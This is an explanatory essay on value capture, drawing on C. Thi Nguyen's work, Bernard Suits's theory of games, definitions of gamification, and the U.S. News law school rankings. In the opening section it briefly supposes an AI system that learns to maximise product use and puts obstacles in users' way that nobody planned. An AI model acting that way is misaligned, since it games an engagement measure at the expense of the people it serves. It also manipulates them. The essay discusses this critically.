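# Value capture by gamified metrics, and obstacles engineered to hold attention

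## Games, scores and obstacles people choose

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a ready-made and usually simplified expression of a value, such as a step count or a follower total, comes to dominate people's thinking about that value. Points, streaks and leaderboards often start this process, because designers borrow them from games to change what people want. Companies that profit from continued use of a product also have a reason to put small obstacles in their users' way, and an AI system that learns to maximise use can end up creating such obstacles without anyone having planned them. But people choose much of the difficulty in their lives, in sport, crafts and study, and an assistant that removes all of it does not help them.

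An invented example helps to distinguish these things. A woman runs most evenings because she enjoys it. She could go home along the flat canal path, but she takes the hill because it is the part she likes. In spring she buys a step counter, which gives her a number at the end of each day. In autumn she installs a running app. When she tries to compare this month with last, the app won't show her the page unless she comes back the next day, even though it already has all the data.

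The number is a score, and by itself it puts nothing in her way. She can ignore it, or walk round the kitchen at eleven at night to bring it up to ten thousand. The hill is a chosen obstacle, a difficulty she accepts because overcoming it is part of what she wants. The lock is an imposed obstacle, meaning one that someone puts in her way for their own purposes and that she would not accept if she understood its purpose. She may well put up with the wait and come back the next day, so the test is whether she would still do so if she knew that the comparison was ready and that the delay existed to bring her back. Some people would, as they do with advent calendars. For a user who enjoys the suspense and knows what it is for, the lock is closer to a chosen obstacle.

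The two obstacles differ in why she puts up with them. Nobody can tell them apart by inspecting them, because both are unnecessary and both slow her down.

### Rules that forbid the easy way

Much later philosophy of games begins from Bernard Suits's definition of game playing. He set it out in the essay *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) and again in his book *The Grasshopper* (first published in 1978), where Aesop's idle grasshopper presents the definition and defends a life of play.

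Golf illustrates the four parts of a game in Suits's account. The goal is to get a ball into a cup, which one can describe without mentioning golf. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, game. The permitted means are chiefly hitting the ball with a club. The rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball over and dropping it in. The player accepts these rules just because accepting them makes the activity possible, which Suits calls the lusory attitude. He summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

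The rules make the goal harder to reach, and winning is possible only within them. Suits points out that shooting a boxing opponent through the head would keep him down for a count of ten but would not win the match. A runner who cuts across the infield may reach the line first without winning the race. According to The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude" Essential for Playing* (2026), Suits's book names three kinds of people who fall short of playing: triflers, who respect the rules but not the goal; cheats, who respect the goal but not the rules; and spoilsports, who respect neither.

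The attitude distinguishes the hill from the lock. Suits illustrates this with a dialogue. Smith wants to travel from A to C, and the quickest way runs through B. B isn't dangerous, but an official tells him that a rule forbids going through it. Smith starts a petition against the rule and asks Jones, who is also setting out for C, to sign. Jones refuses. He has no particular interest in being at C; he wants to get there from A without going through B, and before Robinson does. When Smith explains that he wants to be at C for a good concert, Jones says the officials must have thought Smith was in the race.

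Jones and Smith face the same road and the same detour, but Jones chose the rule as an obstacle and Smith had it imposed on him. Suits adds that "there is a rule against it" is the worst justification for avoiding a course of action in ordinary life, but the only one a player needs in a game. The runner is in Jones's position on her hill but in Smith's at the locked page, because there she wants the comparison and isn't in a race.

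Suits was wrong to think his definition covered all games. Some children's make-believe and certain storytelling games involve no struggle. Nguyen accepts this in *Games* and keeps the definition as a description of one important kind of play. The narrower definition is enough here because the counterexamples are games without obstacles.

### Goals for an evening

Suits leaves open how a person can care so much about getting a ball into a cup. Nguyen's answer begins by separating the goal of a game from the purpose of playing it. The goal is what the player aims at during play, such as crossing the line first. The purpose is the reason for playing, such as money, exercise or a pleasant evening.

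Some players take part in a game because they value winning or what it brings, which Nguyen calls achievement play. A professional poker player wants to win because winning pays, and an Olympic sprinter may want the win for itself. In striving play, the player takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Most people in a city marathon have no other reason to get to the finish line, and they could reach it sooner by taxi. They adopt the goal of getting there on foot because they want to run.

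Nguyen offers his own racquetball matches with his wife as evidence that people engage in striving play. On court he tries as hard as he can to win, yet he would turn down free lessons offered to him alone, because the matches would become lopsided and neither of them would enjoy them. If he valued winning itself, he would accept the lessons, so his refusal suggests that he only needs to want to win while he is playing. Party games such as Twister offer similar evidence, since the fun comes when everyone falls over, but only if they were trying to stay up. These cases make a good argument that striving play exists, though they don't show how common it is.

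Nguyen's *Games and the art of agency* distinguishes striving play from doing something for its own sake. Someone who runs marathons for her health is a striving player if the benefit comes from running rather than from placing well. A striving player can also play for the winnings, as when someone enjoys playing poker and also wants to win the pot.

The goal of a game is therefore what Nguyen calls a disposable end. A person takes it up for a while and then drops it, and it is only partly attached to her ordinary ends. His example is a new board game with green cardboard tokens, which mean nothing to the players before they read the rules. Once they learn that whoever has the most green tokens wins, a shortage of tokens can make them sweat and form desperate plans for two hours. Afterwards they put the tokens in a plastic bag and stop caring about them.

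Striving play also requires players to put their larger purpose out of mind during those two hours and remember it afterward. Nguyen tells of a friend whose ten-year-old son was beating him at Monopoly and enjoying it so much that, whenever the father neared bankruptcy, the boy slipped him cash to keep the game going. This makes sense if the struggle is the point. But a player who reasons this way throughout the game never quite tries to win, and so loses the absorption that made the struggle worth having.

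Camp objects that disposable ends are not especially unusual, since people regularly take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for the sake of health or company. This seems right, and it extends the category of chosen obstacles beyond games. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that games remain distinctive in how they regulate which reasons carry over between the game and the rest of life. A game ends, and its tokens have no value outside it. The step counter has no such boundary, since it gives the runner a number every day and that number concerns their actual health.

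Difficulty alone does not make an obstacle worth choosing. A prominent view held by the philosopher Thomas Hurka comes close to saying it does, because it treats achievement, which grows with difficulty, as the main good of games. Nguyen argues in *Defending Games* that, on this view, equally hard games should be worth roughly the same, and players disagree. One board-game critic gave 9.5 out of 10 to a railway-investment game and 3.5 to another of about the same difficulty, which he found oppressive. Most climbing guidebooks rate each route separately for difficulty and quality, and plenty of easy climbs have four stars while plenty of hard ones have none. Hurka can answer some of this by counting partial progress as achievement, or by measuring difficulty against the player's own abilities. The guidebooks are harder for him to explain, because printing both ratings would serve little purpose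 if climbers could infer one from the other. Even an exact measurement of how hard something is therefore doesn't show whether anyone wants it to be that hard.

### What counts as gamification

The step counter is one of many products that add features from games to something else. *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (Deterding, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) defines gamification as "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts", the definition that later writers cite most.

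It is hard to define a game "element". Deterding and colleagues considered a list of ten ingredients of great games, including avatars, ranks, teams and time pressure, and conceded that all of them also appear outside games. They settled for elements characteristic of games, meaning those that appear in most games, that people readily associate with games, and that play a significant part in them. They called this a heuristic. Deterding (2012) was more doubtful still in a later post under the paper's title. In the discussion below the post, he asked whether it is a game element if an app lets users set themselves goals. Psychologists and managers have long used goal-setting.

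The definition's second limitation is that it concerns only the product, so the runner's counter, if it awards badges, counts as gamification even if she never looks at it. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, Nguyen calls technology that offers points and scores "design for gamification", and says gamification happens only when a user adopts those points as primary motives during the activity. While the counter sits in a drawer, it is just design for gamification, but gamification occurs when she circles the kitchen at night to get her last four hundred steps.

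People can adopt a score in this sense without liking it. Nguyen cites Disney, which ranked its hospitality workers by speed on leaderboards. Productivity and injuries both rose. The workers called the system the "electronic whip" and said it motivated them even though they detested it. They had a player's motive without the lusory attitude, since they had never agreed to play.

In *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play*, Egerton (2025) defines gamification so that even a video game can be gamified, which he thinks earlier definitions make either impossible or trivial. His definition has three conditions: someone modifies an activity by adding features widely recognised as game-like; these features change the motives of at least some participants, so that they pursue goals that depend on the features; and the activity remains the same kind of activity.

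Egerton tests the conditions on small cases. In one, a bored shop manager secretly scores his staff as he watches them on the security cameras. Their work is not gamified, because they never learn of the scoring and so their motives do not change. In another, a man idly kicking a ball against a wall is joined by a friend, and they begin taking penalties. Their motives have changed, but so has the activity, because they are now playing a game. Freeletics, an app that adds experience points and a leaderboard to interval training, meets all three conditions, because some users now train for the points but are still doing interval training. Egerton admits that the line between a modified activity and a new one is vague.

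Egerton's third condition conflicts with Nguyen's claim that gamification changes the nature of an activity by changing its goals, but mostly in wording. Someone who runs for the sake of the step total is still running, as Egerton requires, but no longer has the aim they set out with in spring, which is Nguyen's complaint. They do disagree about whose motives count. Nguyen's test applies to one user at a time, whereas Egerton's needs only some users to respond.

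Gamification can be defined, for most purposes, as adding game-like features, such as points, levels or streaks, to an activity in order to change what motivates people in it. Whether it works on a particular person is a question of fact. Nguyen's worry about the cases where it does work follows from his account of disposable ends. Simple, artificial goals do little harm in a game because players usually keep them separate from the rest of life. But exercise, conversation and schooling already have purposes, and a score that starts to motivate people in these activities competes with those purposes.

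To a company, engagement is measured use of its product, such as time spent, return visits or messages sent. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone does rather than what she says. When the runner opens the app the next morning to unlock her comparison, the visit counts as engagement. An analyst who relies on revealed preference may take it as a sign that she likes the app as it is, but the record would be the same whether she came back for pleasure or to unlock the comparison.

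## How a score takes the place of the value it stood for

An analyst cannot tell from the runner's record why she opened the app, and after a year of step counts, the runner herself might have trouble saying why she runs. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) tries to explain how this happens. He begins with a relative who had planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley both wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily step targets.

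Nguyen guesses that the couple never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, while nothing on the trip measured the opera or the companionship. The story is second-hand and its account of motives is a guess, so it proves little. But it clearly illustrates the behavior the theory has to explain, in which people act for weeks against things they would probably still say they cared about.

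### Three conditions and what they exclude

Value capture happens, on Nguyen's definition, when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or only half-formed, or is still developing such values.
2. They are in a setting, often an institution, that presents them with an explicit expression of some value. This expression is typically simplified, standardized or numerical.
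3. That expression, in unmodified form, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

Value capture can occur with or without consent. Someone who buys a Fitbit because she knows the score will get her off the sofa can meet all three conditions, and so can someone whose employer brainwashes her. Whether a person's values are captured depends on how she uses the external value once she has it, and the words "unmodified" and "dominate" exclude many cases.

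The word "unmodified" in the definition excludes most of what people learn from each other. For example, a friend of Nguyen's taught him to hear the thrill of live improvisation in jazz. He relied on her guidance at first, then gradually worked out what moved him. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she did. People often get their first values from parents, religions and teachers, and this isn't capture so long as they go on to adjust them. The definition therefore doesn't require people to invent their values alone, which would be an absurd standard.

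"Dominate" excludes what this report calls a controlled proxy, a simple measure that a person uses but checks, changes or drops in light of her fuller values. Nguyen imagines wanting to be healthy in a sense that is hard to put into words: feeling good in his body, moving easily, losing the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop. Nobody can use all of that as a guide on a busy day, so he aims for a step count. After a few months he asks whether he feels better. He carries on if he does, tries something else if he doesn't, and adds other goals if the answer is mixed. Between these reviews he may pursue steps as hard as John and Shelley did.

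People can also use a metric for information without being captured by it. Suppose someone wants to work on immigration reform as a legal activist. She consults the law school rankings because a well-known school will give her influence, but she weighs that against how well each school would teach her the work, rather than simply choosing the highest-ranked school that admits her.

These exclusions make the theory more plausible, but they also make capture hard to observe. When the runner circles her kitchen at eleven at night, she may still be using her step count as a proxy she controls, or the count may have replaced what it stood for. It depends on whether she ever asks what the steps are doing for her, and whether she would act on the answer. Suppose she gives up the hill for the flat canal path because it is longer and adds two thousand steps. That would be fine as an experiment, but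 it looks like capture if she misses the hill and it never occurs to her that this counts against the new route.

Nguyen doesn't say how often a person must step back to remain in control, and there may be no general answer. He thinks many cases of capture begin with innocent proxies. People have told him that they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

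### Varieties of capture

Replacement happens when a person has settled values and loses them to a metric. Other people never settle on values of their own, because adopting a ready-made one saves them the slow and sometimes painful work of finding out what they want. Nguyen calls this a shortcut. Shortcuts are harder to notice because the person has no earlier aim to compare with the metric. A student may have wanted high grades for as long as she has wanted anything from school, while someone who used to love her work and now thinks only about her salary can remember the difference.

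Cases of value capture also differ in how much of the value the metric takes over. In wholesale capture, people change how they describe what they care about. For example, someone who entered a career for joy now wants the money and will say so. In application capture, people still state their old values but use the metric to judge whether they have met them. Nguyen's example is an academic who would say at any point in his career that he cares about truth and understanding. But he judges an article's success by its citations and the rank of the journal, then writes more articles like the ones that did well.

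Application capture is hard to study by asking people what they value, because the academic will give the same answers he gave at twenty-five. It also undermines the review that keeps a proxy under control. The runner might sincerely ask whether her step counter has made her fitter, but if she answers by looking at her average steps, her review cannot show that the counter has failed.

Nguyen says this happened to him. In an interview that appears in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he describes entering philosophy to think about the meaning of life, and learning only in graduate school that the profession ranks its journals and departments by status. The top journals mostly wanted small technical moves. He became obsessed with climbing the rankings and wrote philosophy that bored him. Eventually he realised that he had turned down law and Silicon Valley for a badly paid job that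 made sense only if he loved the work, and he now hated it. He seems to have escaped because he took his boredom seriously as evidence, even though the rankings did not record it.

Value capture can also happen to groups. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen summarizes, the committee behind the index issued the ranking with a lengthy report on the complexity of quality of life, and called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in moving up the list, although no concrete reward depended on it. Their behaviour is therefore hard to explain by money, though the prestige of a higher place may still have been an incentive.

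### Why institutions prefer the acre

Nguyen thinks that replacing bad metrics with better ones is unlikely to work, because the features that make a measure useful to a large institution also make it a poor personal value. He takes this argument largely from historians and social scientists who study quantification.

The central idea, portability, comes from Theodore Porter's history *Trust in Numbers* (1995). A written assessment can be subtle and sensitive to context, but readers need a lot of shared background to understand it. Administrators who deal with thousands of cases, or who report to people far away, don't have that background. They need portable information, so they remove whatever depends on local knowledge. This leaves a number that a stranger can read and add to other numbers.

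Land measurement shows what is lost when a standard measure replaces a local one. The English once measured land in hides, each the amount needed to support an average family. A hide was small in a fertile river valley and large in poor country. If a king wanted to reward his soldiers equally, a hide each was fairer than ten acres each, because ten acres of marsh wouldn't feed anyone. But only locals could say how big a hide was, since it depended on soil, weather and even the movements of game. A distant official could check a count of acres but had no way to check their answer. On Porter's account, measures like the acre displaced the hide as government became more centralized, and officials lost information about what the land was good for.

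James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes the same process from the official's side. He argues that large institutions, corporations as well as governments, can manage only what is legible to them, meaning what someone has already put into a standard form that their procedures can handle. School grades are an example. A teacher who only wanted to help her students could write each of them comments, and might advise a future nurse differently from a future journalist. The historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, whom Nguyen cites, argue that standardized grades spread because administrators and employers wanted something they could read quickly. An admissions officer can sort applicants by grade average and discard everyone below a line, which nobody can do with comments.

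Institutions also need rules that different employees will apply in the same way. One of Nguyen's own rules is to exercise each day until he gets a pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling. This works well for him because he recognizes the feeling reliably, but no organisation could write the rule into a policy or audit it.

Even a well-run charity with good intentions needs information that people can understand outside its original context, just as a tax office does. Institutional measures therefore tend to be narrow, because they leave out whatever can't be understood that way, and rigid, because they stop being comparable once people start adjusting them. For example, a Fitbit wearer can lower her goal from ten thousand steps to eight thousand, but she can't change what the device counts as a step.

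Targets can be too narrow even when the people they apply to write them. Nguyen illustrates this with a slightly fictionalized episode from his own university, where the humanities departments joined forces against budget cuts. They had to bring the administration a few clear demands that a changing group of representatives could track for years, and they settled on 5 percent more faculty positions and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked to push for creative work and a diversity of intellectual interests, but nobody had a way of tracking either. He calls it value swamping when targets of this kind come to dominate the reasoning of the people who helped to set them. The example suggests that scale causes much of the narrowing, whoever is in charge.

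### Why people take the numbers to heart

This explains why institutions produce such measures, but not why people care about them outside work. An academic could use citation counts only in grant applications and forget them at the weekend. Nguyen gives several reasons why people often keep caring about them.

One reason a score can replace the value it stood for is that people mistake ease of understanding for truth. Psychologists call how easy or hard it feels to process information "cognitive fluency", and they have found that people more readily believe claims that are familiar or printed in a more legible font. This rule of thumb has some basis, since people tend to process information more easily in subjects they know well. Nguyen extends the finding to numbers, which are very familiar. A ranking feels clearer than an applicant's vague sense that she would fit in at a certain school,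 so she trusts the ranking more. This is plausible, but the evidence about fonts and repetition doesn't establish it. Establishing it would require experiments that present the same evaluation with and without a number, and Nguyen doesn't cite any.

He also argues that being able to explain something is usually a sign of understanding it, but metrics are very easy to explain because someone has removed the context that made the subject difficult. A person who can justify her choice by pointing to a ranking may therefore feel that she understands the choice better than she does.

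Clear values are also pleasant, a point that draws on Nguyen's theory of games. Two hours with the green cardboard tokens are a relief partly because the players know exactly what they want and how well they are doing. People rarely know this in ordinary life, where goals conflict and it can be hard to tell whether one has been a good friend or had a good year. Someone who adopts a metric as her aim gets some of the clarity of a game in her exercise or her career, but she has to simplify the aim first.

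The pleasure is greater when other people adopt the same metric. Nguyen asks the reader to explain a profound love of some weird old comedy, or why a sour cabbage casserole is so comforting on a bleak day. Such explanations often fail because they depend on a lifetime of particular experiences. People can understand a follower count or a grade average without that background. This helps explain why groups find it so hard to resist capture. A member who objects to the metric has to make a long and uncertain case, while everyone else can cite a figure. Nguyen has seen committees agree that they cared most about something like fostering curiosity, and then make their daily decisions by whatever clear metric was available.

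Twitter (now X) combines most of these attractions. In Nguyen's example, people join to connect with others and have fun, but some come to care more about their likes, retweets and followers. He stresses that the interface presents these counts as scores, and so as evaluations of what the user has written. Yet a like adds one to the total whether the reader learned something, laughed, or enjoyed seeing an opponent humiliated. Users can't change how the platform counts. Because everyone sees the same totals, the score provides a shared standard of success in conversation, where people would otherwise have many different ones.

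Nguyen compares this to the extended mind thesis, according to which a notebook that someone constantly relies on can count as part of her memory. If so, he suggests, a person who constantly relies on likes has added to her mind an external standard of evaluation that a company built and maintains. Even if the thesis is wrong, someone who decides whether her joke was funny by checking its likes has handed over a judgement she used to make herself, even if she would still say that she posts for fun. A campaigner who tracks her followers because she needs an audience for a petition has not handed over a judgement in this way.

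### The law school rankings

Nguyen's most fully developed case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who spent years studying how the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* changed American legal education. Nguyen's claim that there were no law school rankings before the magazine's is slightly too strong. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) explains that a few academics published short lists in the 1970s, and that the magazine itself printed a top twenty in 1987 after polling deans. The magazine's rankings then became annual in 1990 and, from 1992, covered every accredited school in the country.

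*Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) lists the main weights in the U.S. News law school rankings as 40 percent for reputation among academics and practitioners, 25 percent for selectivity, 20 percent for graduates' employment and 15 percent for faculty resources. The magazine then set the top school's total at 100 and scaled the rest to match, so if Yale had 22 points and Alabama 10.4, Alabama scored 47.3. Nothing about legal education requires reputation to count for 40 percent, however precise the formula looks. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor, built a website where applicants could set their own weights, and even small changes reordered the list substantially.

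The ranks were also much less stable than they looked. Sauder and Lancaster reconstructed the scores for 2000 to 2003 and found that they roughly followed a bell curve, with many schools bunched in the middle. The magazine drew its tier boundaries there, where scores differed least. In a typical year about 68 percent of the top fifty schools changed rank, largely because of tiny changes in their own scores or their neighbours'.

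Schools responded anyway. Sauder and Espeland draw on 140 interviews with administrators, faculty and staff, who described spending more on marketing to improve their reputation scores and on merit scholarships to attract students with high marks on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). One dean thought an applicant was probably an immature slacker but admitted him because his LSAT score of 162 was high for the school. Careers staff who had taken the job to advise students worked on employment figures instead. One director and her staff of four worked for most of six weeks a year on tracing graduates who hadn't replied, and considered hiring private detectives. The magazine counted any job as employment, and another interviewee described pressure to get graduates into work of any kind, such as painting nails in a beauty salon, until the figures had been collected.

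The stakes are enough to explain the schools' behaviour. In 1998 the University of Texas fell from 18th to 29th because 61 graduates had not returned a survey, and the magazine assumed that three quarters of graduates who didn't respond were unemployed. Trustees, donors and employers all watched the rankings. Most administrators thought the rankings did harm, and Sauder and Lancaster report that 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter in 2003 warning applicants about what they left out. Nguyen therefore allows that the schools may have been responding to perverse incentives. A dean can work to raise a school's rank while despising the rankings, much as Disney's hospitality workers hurried to keep up on a leaderboard they hated.

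But the schools are a less clear case than the deans. Sauder and Espeland found that at many schools, candidates for dean now needed to bring a plan for raising the rank to their interviews. One school drove out an admissions dean who did not believe in selecting on numbers alone, and paid his successor partly according to the numbers he brought in. An administrator at another school remembered a former dean who liked to say that the world didn't need another copy of a certain top-ten school. That dean's successor wanted to move up a level, and the magazine's list was the obvious way to measure that. An institution can evidently come to aim at its rank through a series of appointments, without any individual changing his mind. Since Nguyen's definition covers groups, this looks like a way that value capture can happen to a group but not to a single person.

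Nguyen's main example is law school applicants. Before the rankings, he reports, students learned about schools by reading about their missions, talking to people and visiting. Some schools trained corporate lawyers while others served poor communities nearby, and choosing between them made students think about what they wanted from a legal career. In *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that the rankings had come to dominate the choice. Most applicants seemed to care about rank directly and assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list. The Russell Sage Foundation's summary of the book, which it published, adds that applicants came to see rankings as expressions of their own abilities.

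The statistical evidence comes from Sauder and Lancaster, who used data on law schools from 1996 to 2003. Their model gave every school its own baseline, which removes the influence of fixed features such as location or a famous tax programme. Rank still had significant effects on the decisions of both applicants and schools. This shows that applicants paid attention to rank, but not why. An applicant who followed the ranking may simply have believed that it tracked quality. She would often have been wrong, since many changes in rank were little more than noise, but she could still have wanted a good legal education.

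VanZandt notes in *Review of Engines of Anxiety* that top law firms use the rank of an applicant's school as their main screening device, and that federal judges consult it when they hire clerks. A student who wants one of those jobs has good reason to follow the rankings, whatever she thinks of them. Nguyen acknowledges that some students were only responding to incentives of this kind. The claim that most were not is based on how applicants talked, and those who discuss rankings on internet forums may be more preoccupied with them than other applicants are. A better test would be whether applicants whose careers don't depend on rank, such as people who plan to join a family practice at home, still choose the higher-ranked school. The interviews and forum posts are good evidence that capture occurred among applicants, but its extent remains uncertain.

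Business schools are a useful comparison because several publications rank them and the lists disagree. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 30 business school administrators, who described many of the same pressures, but deans also said that small changes in rank mattered less and that outsiders were more sceptical. This fits Nguyen's account. A student who faces five conflicting lists has to decide which one measures what she cares about, so she needs some idea of what that is.

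### The puzzle of *The Score*

If clear scores do all this, it is odd that people enjoy them so much in games. Nguyen takes up this problem in *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, a book for general readers published in January 2026. He had one theory in which simple scoring systems make delightful play possible and another in which they destroy what matters, and he needed to explain how both could be true.

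According to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), which reports a public conversation about the book, Nguyen's answer is partly that people choose to play games and can ask afterwards whether they were fun or worth the effort, whereas institutional scores are pervasive and compulsory. A player who dislikes a board game can suggest another one next week, but a student who dislikes grades will keep getting them. Nguyen also writes, in a passage that appears in Reactor's *Gaming, Metrics, and The Value of Ignoring Recipes* (2026), that the value of a result in a game can't be separated from the value of playing for it. Game designers choose a scoring system for the experience it will give players, while people who design institutional metrics rarely think about what it will be like to pursue them.

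The book puts less weight on gamification than Nguyen's earlier work did. He explains in Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) that he set out to write about the past twenty years of algorithms and gamification, but came to see them as one part of a 400-year spread of bureaucratic measurement.

Choice can't be the whole answer, though. Nobody made Nguyen take up climbing or care about the grades, yet he became desperate to complete a route at the next grade of difficulty. According to Prospect, the more he wanted it, the worse he climbed. Nguyen also writes in his 2024 paper that people can enter value capture with full consent. The chance to step back afterwards is a more promising part of the answer. After another climber told him to savour the moment, he began to pay attention to the movement itself, and climbing became a joy again. He could step back easily because nothing else depended on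 the grades, whereas an academic who stops caring about journal rankings still has a promotion committee that cares about them. Compulsion seems to matter more in making a score hard to give up than in getting people to adopt it.

Reviewers have raised other doubts. One, on longform.social, finds the book repetitive and wishes it had looked more closely at scoring systems instead of covering metrics in exhaustive detail. The novelist Ruthanna Emrys, who wrote the Reactor review and largely admires the book, thinks it is a bit dismissive of the power people get from standardization. Her example is the printing press, which the book treats mainly as a way of centralizing official speech, although printing also helped heretics and revolutionaries spread their ideas.

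Nguyen would agree with some of this. He told Prospect that he thinks in terms of trade-offs, and in a conversation described by the Tanner Humanities Center he granted that institutions often need metrics to detect discrimination and prevent corruption. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Emrys used to develop measures for the US government to test whether new technologies did what their sellers claimed, and she thinks that without such checks officials end up buying on the strength of the sales pitch. She also recalls a project in which her team never got a solid measurement, although she is fairly sure that one of the products went on to save a lot of lives.

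## Whether value capture makes lives worse

John and Shelley, who skipped the opera to reach their step counts, may have had a good holiday. They presumably came home fitter, and they had a clear measure of how each day had gone. A wristband had changed what they cared about, but parents, teachers and friends do that too, and few people consider it harmful in itself. Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always bad. He compares it to outsourcing, in which a firm gets standard parts quickly but gives up control over their details. People who adopt a ready-made value get something clear and usable, and in his 2024 paper Nguyen tries to explain what they lose.

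### The tailoring argument

Nguyen's main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn which aims suit them by living with those aims and noticing how life goes.
2. Their lives go better when they can adjust their aims in response.
3. People can't adjust an institutional metric, and the institution designed it for counting and comparing, without knowing how any particular life would go under it.
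4. So people who adopt such a metric unchanged tend to have aims that fit them worse than aims they had adjusted for themselves.

The idea that people learn their aims from experience comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's book *Practical Induction* (1997). Millgram thinks nobody can work out a specific aim, such as a runner's wish for a better marathon time or a novelist's wish for realistic characters, from a general idea like happiness. People try aims out instead. Someone enters a profession, takes on its goals, and is either absorbed in her days or bored and listless. Her interest or boredom is evidence of how well those goals suit her.

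Nguyen uses his own rock climbing as an example. Some climbers flourish by trying to move up the standard scale of difficulty, but that aim filled his climbing days with dread. After he learned to savour the movement, he looked for the most elegant routes and tried to climb them with as much delicacy and control as he could. In *The Score*, Nguyen recalls that the friend who prompted this change would frown after climbing a route in an ugly way, then climb it again and again until the movement felt beautiful.

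While Nguyen accepted the scale, he was already getting plenty of the feedback that Millgram describes. But he felt his misery as inadequacy, so he first treated it as evidence about his climbing and only later as evidence about the scale. Value capture may do the most harm when people still notice that they are bored or unhappy but blame their performance.

The claim about institutions follows from their need for portable measures. Nguyen adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that central planners can serve only the average person. He also draws an analogy with one defence of democracy, that citizens should help make laws because they know things about their own circumstances that nobody else does. Likewise, people know more than a wristband manufacturer about how their own exercise is going.

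Groups also need aims that fit them. The urban writer Jane Jacobs observed that people in dense cities learn to prize privacy. They avoid needless eye contact and stay out of nearby conversations, because otherwise they would never get any peace. Eager friendliness makes more sense in a village. Improvising comedians have a rule of accepting each other's suggestions and building on them. This works very well on stage but would ruin a philosophy seminar.

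Egerton extends the worry to video games. Players used to invent many of their own challenges. For example, a guide from 2002 explains how to finish *Final Fantasy VII* without using one of its main mechanics. Since about 2005, console makers have built in standard achievements, which reward things like finishing a level without dying. Egerton argues that these favour players who want to win or to struggle. Other players want to act as their character would, even if that makes them lose the match, or to see what happens when they attack a room full of guards. These players have to decide for themselves what counts as success, and he thinks this is harder when the industry builds in achievements everywhere. He gives no figures on whether players now invent fewer challenges.

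The tailoring argument seems right about what tends to happen, but the feedback it relies on can mislead. Nguyen agrees with the philosopher Talbot Brewer that newcomers often can't see the value of an activity until they have spent a long time doing it. A beginner who treated the tedium of scales as evidence against the violin would give up too soon. Standard aims also suit some people well, as the difficulty scale suits some climbers, and a person who is bad at choosing aims may do better with a ready-made one.

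### Consent and autonomy

One objection is that people buy trackers because they want help changing their behavior. The game designer Jane McGonigal, in *Reality Is Broken* (2011), defends gamification as a force for good because it can make monotonous tasks fun. Someone who has tried for years to exercise seems to gain control over her life when a device finally gets her to do it. *Reflections on the Gamification of Fitness* (Blog of the APA, 2023) adds that John Stuart Mill would approve of such apps, since they can give pleasure at the time and better health later. However, Wieczorek (2024), in *Would John Dewey Wear a Fitbit?*, notes that research hasn't settled whether self-tracking increases people's control over their habits.

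Nguyen accepts that people often consent to value capture with some understanding of how it works. He argues that the harm comes from the content of the values, however a person acquired them. He compares a captured person to someone who clicks "accept" on a software licence. She has consented and is responsible for that, but she could only take or leave the whole package. Similarly, a Fitbit wearer can only take or leave the device's definition of a step.

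The comparison shows that she has little control over the details, but not that she is worse off, since people often accept software licences and rarely suffer for it. Nguyen therefore needs the tailoring argument to explain why this package is likely to be bad.

A defender of trackers might add that the wearer did her thinking once, when she bought the device. This is a good defence if she sometimes asks whether the decision still makes sense, but then the step count is a controlled proxy and her values have not been captured. If she never asks, her consent covers less than it appears to. Nguyen told Science Friday that when he took up dieting, climbing and philosophy, he could at first mostly ignore the scoring systems nearby, but he drifted into caring about the scores themselves. He had agreed to have scores around without ever agreeing to be guided by them.

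The drift may have damaged his autonomy. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, Nguyen states that people who internalise metrics damage their own autonomy, but by 2024 he was undecided. He explains that this was the main argument of an earlier version of the paper, and that he gave it up because of feminist work on relational autonomy, a family of views on which relationships help to make self-government possible. If capture were wrong because the values come from outside, then a friend who taught someone to love jazz would have wronged that person too. The tailoring argument avoids this problem because it treats control over one's values as useful, whether or not it is also good in itself.

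Nguyen hasn't entirely given up the older view. In the abstract of the published article, he still says that captured people outsource a core process of their autonomy (Nguyen 2024). John Owens and Alan Cribb have argued that although trackers can't remove the social inequalities that stop people acting on their decisions, they may help people deliberate for themselves. Nguyen replies in a footnote that trackers significantly undermine this deliberation too. This claim is hard to reconcile with being undecided about autonomy, but the tailoring argument doesn't depend on it.

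Philosophers have begun a related dispute over AI. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman and colleagues defend their concern that interacting with AI systems can change people's values inauthentically, which Aboodi (2025) had criticised. Anyone who holds such a view has to explain which outside influences are acceptable, the same difficulty that Nguyen met.

### Ridge's drinker

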